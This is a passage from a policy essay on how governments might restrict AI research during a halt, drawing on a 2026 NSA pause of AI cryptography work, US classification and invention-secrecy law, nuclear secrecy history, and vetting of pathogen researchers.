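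Between those two reports, on 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, however, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns what, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026).

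The government told organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. These codes rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses the models found do not affect the official American standards for them.

### Whether the work stopped

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

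The statement read, if anything, as a defence of the research, and it announced no pause. The companies called such testing "best practice", because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the view of Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A day later, two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei's account leaves open whether all three complied.

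The statement and the leaks may both be accurate. A company could stop looking for new attacks while still testing what a model can do before release, and nothing in the statement ruled out a pause. The company's consultation with the government on "what to disclose and when" might also explain why the statement didn't mention a pause. But anyone who read only the statement would have had no reason to think any research had stopped.

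The NSA's position was also unclear. On 8 December it denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial does not settle whether it made that request, because a pause in one field need not slow AI in general.

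### What the NSA proposed

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, which would in effect license them.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit what commercial users could do with AI models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

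The first look resembles the 1981 scheme, except that companies might have no right to refuse. It also comes earlier, because the NSA would see findings, including trade secrets, whether or not anyone meant to publish them.

The proposed limit on users has no real equivalent in the 1970s, when a cryptographer's pencil and paper could not be made to block certain problems. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) reports that the limit would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and researchers it approves. The programme calls the NSA's move a directive, whereas Reuters' sources described the pause as a request and the rules as still under consideration.

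Nobody has publicly identified a law behind any of this. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. Democracy Now! called the NSA's legal authority unclear, and Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no order in their statement, so the pauses seem to have rested on requests. Companies may still find it hard to refuse an agency that already inspects their products. VandeHei describes something "like a secret regulatory regime", in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

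### The dispute over containment

A working attack on common encryption could expose bank transfers, medical records and private messages worldwide, and replacing that encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their move to post-quantum cryptography as aggressive, yet they expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank will probably take longer. If someone published a method now, attackers would be able to use it before almost anyone had switched.

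Upgrading also cannot protect messages that an enemy has already copied. Castro cites an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted material now, presumably to read later. If a method of breaking the encryption leaked, they could read that material however quickly people changed their software, so there is a good case for keeping the method secret for a long time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. He called encryption a special case because the state's interest in it is so strong.

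Critics object mostly to limits on the research, and much less to withholding particular attacks. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on looking for weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts make the same complaint. Cryptographers trust a code because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. If the best AI models are no longer used for this testing, everyone will be moving to new codes that haven't been through the hardest test available. Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, has already raised questions about the safety margins of some designs.

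Foreign competition is another concern. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert who used to work for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and Chinese laboratories may not be equally close in cryptography. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, asks whether American rules would make anyone safer while China remained free to continue.

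Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other. This seems to me better evidence for Soghoian's point than any estimate of how far China lags, because if two companies could do it, a third probably can.

The rules would also place a heavy burden on foreigners. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify the results of some non-American cryptographers, who would then lose the right to read their own work.

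Many critics do not trust the NSA to choose between defence and spying. The agency protects American systems, but it also breaks into other people's, and unrepaired weaknesses help it do that. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there, as Wheatley reports. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, support this suspicion. They showed that the agency had secretly influenced an official standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards body later withdrew. If the agency saw every research finding first, it could leave some weaknesses unrepaired, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

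### How well the precedent fits a halt

A halt on AI would require much longer secrecy than the cryptographers' case for containment does. An attack on an old code loses most of its value once people have replaced the code and the stolen messages are out of date. But a cheaper way to train AI models would stay useful for as long as the halt lasted, and no upgrade would make it harmless. Officials would have to keep it secret for decades, and even IBM kept differential cryptanalysis from outsiders for only about 16 years.

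A halt would have one advantage over the controls of the 1970s, because research on the most capable AI systems is concentrated in a few companies. If Reuters' sources are right, the NSA stopped a whole line of work at three of them just by asking. The same approach could restrain much frontier research while directly affecting only a few thousand people. But an informal request is harder to challenge publicly. Davida had a written order that he could show to his chancellor and the newspapers, and the government withdrew it within about two months. The researchers who stopped work in 2026 had nothing similar to contest, and the pause remained secret until journalists heard about it.

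A request to three companies would not reach the student with eight rented chips. Limits on users might, if the student used a commercial AI model to design or run the experiments and the developer had trained it to refuse such work. These refusals would be easy to impose and would not require anyone to read the student's messages, but they would also hinder people working on permitted applications, because their questions about efficient training would look much the same. The student could avoid the refusals by switching to an openly available model or by working without AI, as Merkle did.

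## Could AI results be classified?

The NSA slowed AI cryptography research in 2026 by asking companies to pause, and in principle they could have refused. Classification would remove that choice, because sharing a classified result with someone who lacks clearance can lead to prison. American law has three ways to make a scientific result secret. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information no matter who produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions that someone has tried to patent. These laws would not cover most private AI research, so a government planning a halt would need a new law.

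### Information the government owns or controls

Most American secrets fall under an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009. An authorised official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do to national security. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone has produced for it. The 1978 version was more explicit about private science. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains that officials could not classify the results of non-government research unless the researcher had used classified information or the government had acquired a property interest in the product.

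These rules would let the government classify AI research in its own laboratories and much of the work that companies do for it under contract. It has begun to classify some AI testing. In June 2026 the White House issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The government could also buy the rights to a company's training method and then classify it, but the company could refuse to sell.

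### Restricted Data

Congress went much further for nuclear science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers "all data" on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium and plutonium they need, and on using those materials to produce energy. As Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, such information is "born classified". It is secret from the moment someone produces it, and officials decide only whether to release it. The rule also applies to private work, so a person without clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it.

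The first draft of the law would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information. Congress dropped this plan because the two were too hard to separate. A new Act in 1954 kept the definition almost unchanged but let officials publish secret data that posed no "undue risk" to security. The old test had required them to find no adverse effect at all. From 1955 companies could also get permits to use secret data for civilian purposes such as power reactors.

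The government has seldom forced private researchers to comply, because asking usually worked. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the government asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four did. It has sued a private party to enforce the rule only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

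Under rules from 1998, private work now counts as Restricted Data only if the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. Quist dates the first such decision, on a method of enriching uranium with lasers, to June 2001.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI. Under their scheme, certain agencies could classify particular kinds of AI research, even when private researchers did the work, and publishing it would bring penalties similar to those for leaking other secrets. They think Congress would first have to pass a new law, and they expect courts to treat the scheme as a prior restraint.

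### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Patent Office staff compare each patent application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any that raise concerns to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor cannot get a patent or tell anyone about the invention, and the order binds other people who know of it. Breaking the order can bring a fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent application. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

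Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but they may not know why the agency objected, as Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent version that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats.

The government had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. *Your patent sucks*, an online discussion of the system, gives a later total of 6,543, which fits the 102 new orders and 30 cancellations that *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* reports for 2025.

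Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. From 2020 to 2024, private inventors received an average of 15 a year, out of roughly half a million patent applications annually. They received 18 in 2025. Of the 356 orders issued in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type, which restricts exports but lets inventors disclose their work for legitimate business purposes.

An inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable, and can sue if the agency refuses. The House Committee on Government Operations found this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Defense agencies argued that an inventor loses nothing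 if the government is the only possible customer and chooses not to buy. More recently, FAS's *Invention Secrecy* reports, two inventors of a system to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles settled for $63,000 in 2015.

Researchers can avoid the Act by publishing their work and never applying for a patent. The NSA's director told the House committee that if one inventor had chosen an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 widened this gap by extending the exceptions that let inventors disclose their work first and apply for a patent within a year. AI researchers usually publish their methods or keep them as trade secrets, so the Act would apply to few of those methods.

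### Directive 189

A presidential policy also protects open science. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 after a long dispute over how much the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. The directive leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unlike work that a company keeps private. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict the unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

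The directive therefore offers weaker protection than it first appears to. It tells officials to use classification when they need secrecy, a new law on AI research would override it, and a president could withdraw it without asking Congress. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed it in 2001, the Defense Department told its own staff to follow it in 2010, and it still appears to be in force.

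Recent policy has tightened the conditions on open research without classifying it. The defence acts for 2025 and 2026 withhold Pentagon money from universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU). Under such rules, scientists may have much less freedom to choose their collaborators even if they can still publish their results. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced further steps against foreign influence and theft in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The White House's science strategy of August 2026 calls for "novel security solutions" to protect American research, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Nextgov, 2026).

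### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Physicists began to keep nuclear secrets before any government told them to. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing research on fission. The attempt failed in 1939, largely because Szilard's group could not agree with the French team. American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940. By June, Gregory Breit of the National Academy of Sciences was running a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

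One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks their programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result.

This is the best evidence that withholding a single result can matter, but it is not conclusive. The German sample probably contained impurities, and the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked this out during the war. Army officials apparently decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less than the United States on building a bomb.

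Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, let workers learn only what they needed for their jobs, and few people even at the highest levels of government knew its purpose before Hiroshima. Yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Finding uranium and building plants to process it took much of the programme's remaining time.

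Getting the material was the hardest part for the Americans too. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending up to the end of 1945 went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. In the 1960s the government tested how much protection came from keeping the design secret. It hired a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years.

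Iraq had a similar experience in the 1980s, when it tried to enrich uranium with a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and later declassified. The published science helped, but Iraq still had too little material for a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

Secrecy probably mattered more for the methods of making the material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the designs had been freely available, more countries might have tried to enrich uranium. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and Mark and Scher point out that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one. They suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly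 to this. The difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium probably explains more of it, since a terrorist group couldn't use even a perfect weapon design without one of them.

### Why AI methods are harder to keep secret

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to uranium and plutonium, and better algorithms to nuclear science. A better training method is like a better centrifuge in that it gets more out of a scarce input. But a centrifuge requires special metals and precise engineering, while a training method is only code. International inspectors have assumed for decades that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI capability would shrink about 59,000-fold in a decade if it kept falling threefold a year.

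Much of the important knowledge is also already public. Courses around the world teach the transformer and the standard ways of training it, and no law could make people forget them. A government could classify only future discoveries and the methods that companies have kept secret.

Some Biden administration officials may even have considered classifying the mathematics of AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, said on the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024 that he had told officials in meetings that nobody could lock down AI when people everywhere were learning the mathematics behind it. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI.

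Andreessen did not name the officials, and none is known to have confirmed the exchange. He was explaining why he had decided to support Donald Trump, which gave him a reason to describe the meetings in stark terms. The administration's main order on AI, issued in 2023, made companies report their largest training runs but contained no plan to classify mathematics. If the officials made the comparison, they exaggerated what happened to physics. The 1946 Act controlled nearly all information about atomic energy, but the 1954 Act led to the release of much of it.

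Permitted applications, such as X-ray software, would still need efficient training methods. The government could copy the 1955 permits and let approved companies use classified methods for medical or scientific purposes. Their staff would need clearances, and each new user could leak the method.

Other researchers may also rediscover a classified method, as outsiders did with RSA-type encryption and differential cryptanalysis. AI has many more researchers than cryptography had then. A law that made results secret from the moment they were created would apply to an American who rediscovered a method, but not to a researcher in a country outside the agreement.

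Classification would probably be most useful inside the leading companies. They already keep their best methods from competitors, but engineers often take ideas to rivals when they change jobs. Clearances, strict limits on who sees what, and the threat of prison would make that riskier. Perhaps only dozens of people understand a particular unpublished method, much like a team in a weapons laboratory. Secrecy among so few people could plausibly last for some years, though perhaps not for the whole of a halt.

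### What would happen to the student

Ordinary classification would not apply to the student in the test case, who works on privately rented chips and has never seen classified information. A secrecy order could apply only if the student sought a patent, and compensation for it would be hard to get. During a halt there would be few lawful buyers for a better way to train general-purpose models, so the government could argue that the order had cost the student almost nothing.

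A law modelled on Restricted Data would apply as soon as the experiment succeeded. The student would then unknowingly hold secret information on a laptop and on a cloud company's servers. The supervisor and the friends who had already heard the idea might have secret information too, and their message histories would contain copies.

Telling them might not have been a crime. The Atomic Energy Act punishes a private person for passing on Restricted Data only if they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe that passing it on will do either. A student who didn't know the method was secret would have a reasonable defence. That defence would be weaker during a well-publicised halt, because anyone training AI models would know the government wanted to stop such methods from spreading. The defence would disappear once an official told the student in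 writing that the method was secret.

The student could not easily check in advance. Asking a lawyer or another professor whether the method was secret would mean describing it to someone without clearance. The draft agreement's secure channel for accidental discoveries would help, but only if the student already suspected a problem. If officials classified the detailed list of forbidden subjects, as they have done with the patent list, careful researchers would have to guess what was on it, and many would presumably avoid the whole area.

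The student might then need a clearance to keep reading their own notes. The young physicists who designed a bomb from public sources in the 1960s received clearances because their own ideas were secret under the law. Foreign students generally cannot get a full American clearance, and a large share of AI doctoral students in the United States come from abroad. Even a student with clearance could show the work only to cleared examiners, and some universities refuse to accept secret theses.

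A government could soften this by making a result secret only after an official decision, as the 1998 nuclear rules do for private work. The student would at least get clear notice before facing any penalty. But having a cabinet secretary personally decide each case is practical only when cases are rare. If 1% of 20,000 AI papers a year needed a decision, the secretary would have to make 200 a year.

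Another nuclear rule lets scientists work openly on new ways of enriching uranium until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities. A similar rule for AI would spare students from classification if their ideas came to nothing. But officials would step in only after a method had shown promise, and by then the student would probably have told more people about it.

### The costs of secrecy

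Officials have strong reasons to classify too much, because they may get into trouble for releasing a real secret but hardly ever for withholding harmless information. In 2017 the office that oversees the American system counted about 49 million decisions to classify, most of which repeated an existing secret in a new document. It put the yearly cost of the system at about $18 billion. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information did not need to be secret. Thomas Kean, who led the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be. These are personal estimates, but both people had seen a lot of classified material.

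Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. In 1963 the government placed a secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, a Michigan company. It also classified the tiles. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap, and the Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000 to destroy its waste tiles, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order stayed in force until 1975. An AI method would be cheaper to store, so officials would have even less reason to review its secrecy.

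Outsiders cannot correct mistakes in work they are not allowed to see. Quist writes that the Manhattan Project's strict separation of teams caused a significant delay at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at Oak Ridge. Independent safety researchers need to know how developers train AI models, and most of them have no clearance. Classification would also make it harder for the public to judge the halt itself. If officials wanted to lower the computation limits or monitor more people because algorithms had improved, the evidence for that improvement would be secret.

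A defendant accused of leaking a classified method might want to argue that it didn't work, or that other researchers already knew it. This would require discussing the method, so parts of the case could be closed to the public and argued by lawyers with clearances. Since 1980, judges have also been able to let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary.

Suing the government is often harder still. Nestor explains that judges must dismiss a lawsuit if its basic subject is a state secret. The inventors of the missile defence system raised a free-speech claim only after the Air Force had lifted their secrecy order, and the court ruled that they were too late because they were no longer being silenced.

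## What would licensing AI researchers involve?

Unlike classification, licensing lets officials step in before anyone has discovered anything. Under the draft agreement, a licence could apply only to controlled research, because nobody may do prohibited research. The government would in effect choose who may do research close to what is prohibited.

### What the licence attaches to

Most proposals for AI licences concern companies, models or training runs. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants developers to get a licence before any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes schemes with separate licences for different stages of a model's life. Recent American practice has also focused on models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

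Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has proposed licensing individual AI engineers. Under her plan, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write its own technical standards and police itself. Engineers who broke the rules could lose their licences, and courts would judge engineers' decisions by a malpractice standard, as Lawfare explains. A witness mentioned the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University.

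Sharma's licence is meant to make products safer and would not cover a student's unpaid experiments. A halt would also change the purpose of licensing. Medical boards use licences to keep out incompetent doctors, but during a halt the most competent researchers would be the most likely to find a forbidden method. A skills test would therefore be of little use, and officials would have to judge applicants by their conduct, nationality or associations.

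Plans for a halt stop short of licensing individual researchers. Scher expects an agreement would require high-risk researchers to declare themselves to inspectors and accept monitoring. That would create a register of researchers, which a government could later turn into a licensing system by letting officials refuse registration.

### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

The closest working system is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous organisms and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. In *Catching bugs*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls the program a good precedent for AI because it requires a licence at the research stage but only for high-risk work.

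The programme grew out of two incidents described in *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier. No law stopped people from acquiring them, so Congress passed one in 1996 that led to controls on shipments. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress also required checks on the people who handle such organisms.

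Researchers cannot apply on their own. A registered laboratory must first decide that someone has a legitimate need for access. The applicant then sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health and terrorism records, including classified files, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the people it must refuse:

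- anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and users of illegal drugs
- people who are in the country unlawfully
- anyone whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent or a danger because of mental illness, or has committed to a mental institution
- citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
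- people acting for such a government or for a terrorist organisation
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

The programme may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign agent. No charge or conviction is needed. Some of the mandatory grounds have little to do with biological weapons. For example, someone who has smoked marijuana in the past year can be refused, even where state law allows it.

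The FBI does not test scientific skill, and the programme leaves training to the laboratories. A 1900 German law, by contrast, required scientists to have certain qualifications and a state licence before they worked with dangerous pathogens.

American approval lasts up to three years, and the programme can cancel it at any time if new information comes up. The FBI continuously monitors approved people and can learn automatically when one of them is arrested. It also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a Homeland Security alert system. A person who loses access has 180 days to appeal in writing, but stays barred in the meantime.

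The programme refuses few applicants. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and barred 500 people, or about one for every 177 checks. At the end of that year 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme barred 18 people in 2024, seven for being in the country unlawfully and six because of a conviction. Four people appealed and none succeeded. The rules may also exclude people who never apply, because laboratories presumably avoid nominating anyone who would fail.

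Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. They made 3,412 transfers in that time and lost one shipment, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed by accident. This is a good record, but it is weak evidence about the risk from attackers who avoid laboratories. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out that a skilled person can get most of these organisms from soil or infected animals.

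### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the Justice Department closed its investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a government scientist whose job at an Army laboratory included working with anthrax.

The case never went to trial. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Ivins denied involvement and died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors prepared an indictment, and family members and some friends still maintained his innocence. A scientific committee later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion was based on the whole investigation.

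The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* records that the FBI set up its vetting unit in April 2003, too late to stop the 2001 anthrax letters. But Ivins kept working at the laboratory for years after that, so he presumably passed the check. Background checks cover arrests, convictions and official findings of mental illness, and an established scientist can be dangerous without any of these.

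Laboratories with the most dangerous organisms now have to assess their staff's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. A similar assessment might identify an AI engineer who seems likely to steal a method for money, but it would be much less likely to identify one with a clean record who believes that scientists should publish everything.

The same investigation shows the danger of acting on suspicion. Investigators first tried to build a case against Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the Army laboratory, and later cleared him. Under today's rules, the programme could bar an innocent person in that position for as long as the suspicion lasted.

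### What the rules did to research

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study of how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. According to Morse, they counted papers published before and after 2002, left out those that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover.

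| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* blamed the laws for the decline. But papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If costs would have risen just as much for anthrax and Ebola without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The laws probably caused less than that, because researchers may have turned to more expensive work, such as animal experiments in high-security laboratories. These objections are sound, although Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and so had some reason to defend it.

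The total number of papers rose because the government spent far more on biodefence after the attacks. Research also spread to more institutions. New scientists entered the field at a higher rate, but many soon left, some possibly because they were students who had finished their degrees. American researchers worked less with foreign colleagues on anthrax but not on Ebola. In interviews, scientists said moving samples and getting people into laboratories had become slow, especially with foreign partners.

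Some prominent scientists gave up research on the listed organisms rather than comply. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. According to Berger (2018), the rules may also have indirectly led to abandoned projects and lost training opportunities. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. People who had quit the field were presumably less likely to answer.

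The study mostly measures the whole package of rules, including locks, inventories and inspections, so it cannot show how much vetting alone reduced efficiency. It also covers a field that the government was trying to expand with a surge of money. A halt would bring no such surge for general-purpose AI research, so a similar fall in efficiency would probably reduce the total amount of work. That is the aim for prohibited research, but it would also harm permitted medical or safety research.

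### A worldwide licence for biologists

*Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) proposed that all countries license the scientists and laboratories doing the riskiest biological research. Independent experts would review projects before they began. Local committees would handle the less dangerous work, national authorities the intermediate cases, and an international body the few projects that could cause a global disaster.

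The scheme was meant to apply to governments and companies as well as universities. Harris (2019) notes in *Dual Use Biotechnology Research* that all three already do research with destructive potential, and traces much of the early concern to an Australian mousepox experiment. The scientists were trying to make mice infertile and accidentally made a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Vetting the scientists for criminal records would not have prevented this, so the scheme combined personal licences with review of the work itself.

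No government adopted the plan, and its demands were probably the main obstacle. Steinbruner and colleagues conceded that it had little precedent and that societies might at first settle for weaker protection. Countries would have had to open secret biodefence work to outside review, and in 2001 the United States had already rejected a plan for international inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The timing was also unfavourable, since Steinbruner and colleagues were asking governments to act before a disaster, whereas the American vetting programme followed an attack. A worldwide licence for AI researchers would face the same problems, and a country that refused to join could attract researchers whom other countries had turned down.

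### Limits on sharing knowledge and on travel

A government can also control whom researchers talk to. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and may require a licence. A professor may therefore need to check a student's nationality before explaining controlled technology to them. The rule exempts permanent residents and most research that scientists intend to publish.

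John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking a similar rule on military technology. He was working on a way to control Air Force drones, and gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to restricted data. He also took some of the project's documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export officer had warned him not to. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years.

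Roth's case shows that, under a licence based on nationality, the same explanation can be legal to give to one student in a laboratory and a crime to give to another. The case does not show that ordinary professors face prison for teaching, because Roth had a military contract and had been clearly warned. If a halt used such rules inside the United States, they would exclude many of the country's AI doctoral students but wouldn't stop an American from developing a forbidden method.

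China has restricted the movement of AI researchers instead. Press reports in early 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that the AI company DeepSeek had kept some employees' passports. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed permission to leave the country, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reports. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies.

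Chinese regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026 let officials stop people from leaving the country if their travel might endanger its industrial or technological security. Later that month, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the government had begun requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval before leaving, even for short holidays. 吳 writes that this is not a complete travel ban, and that the list of people covered is expected to grow. In July, Chinese officials were also considering whether to make leaking AI technology a national security offence, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

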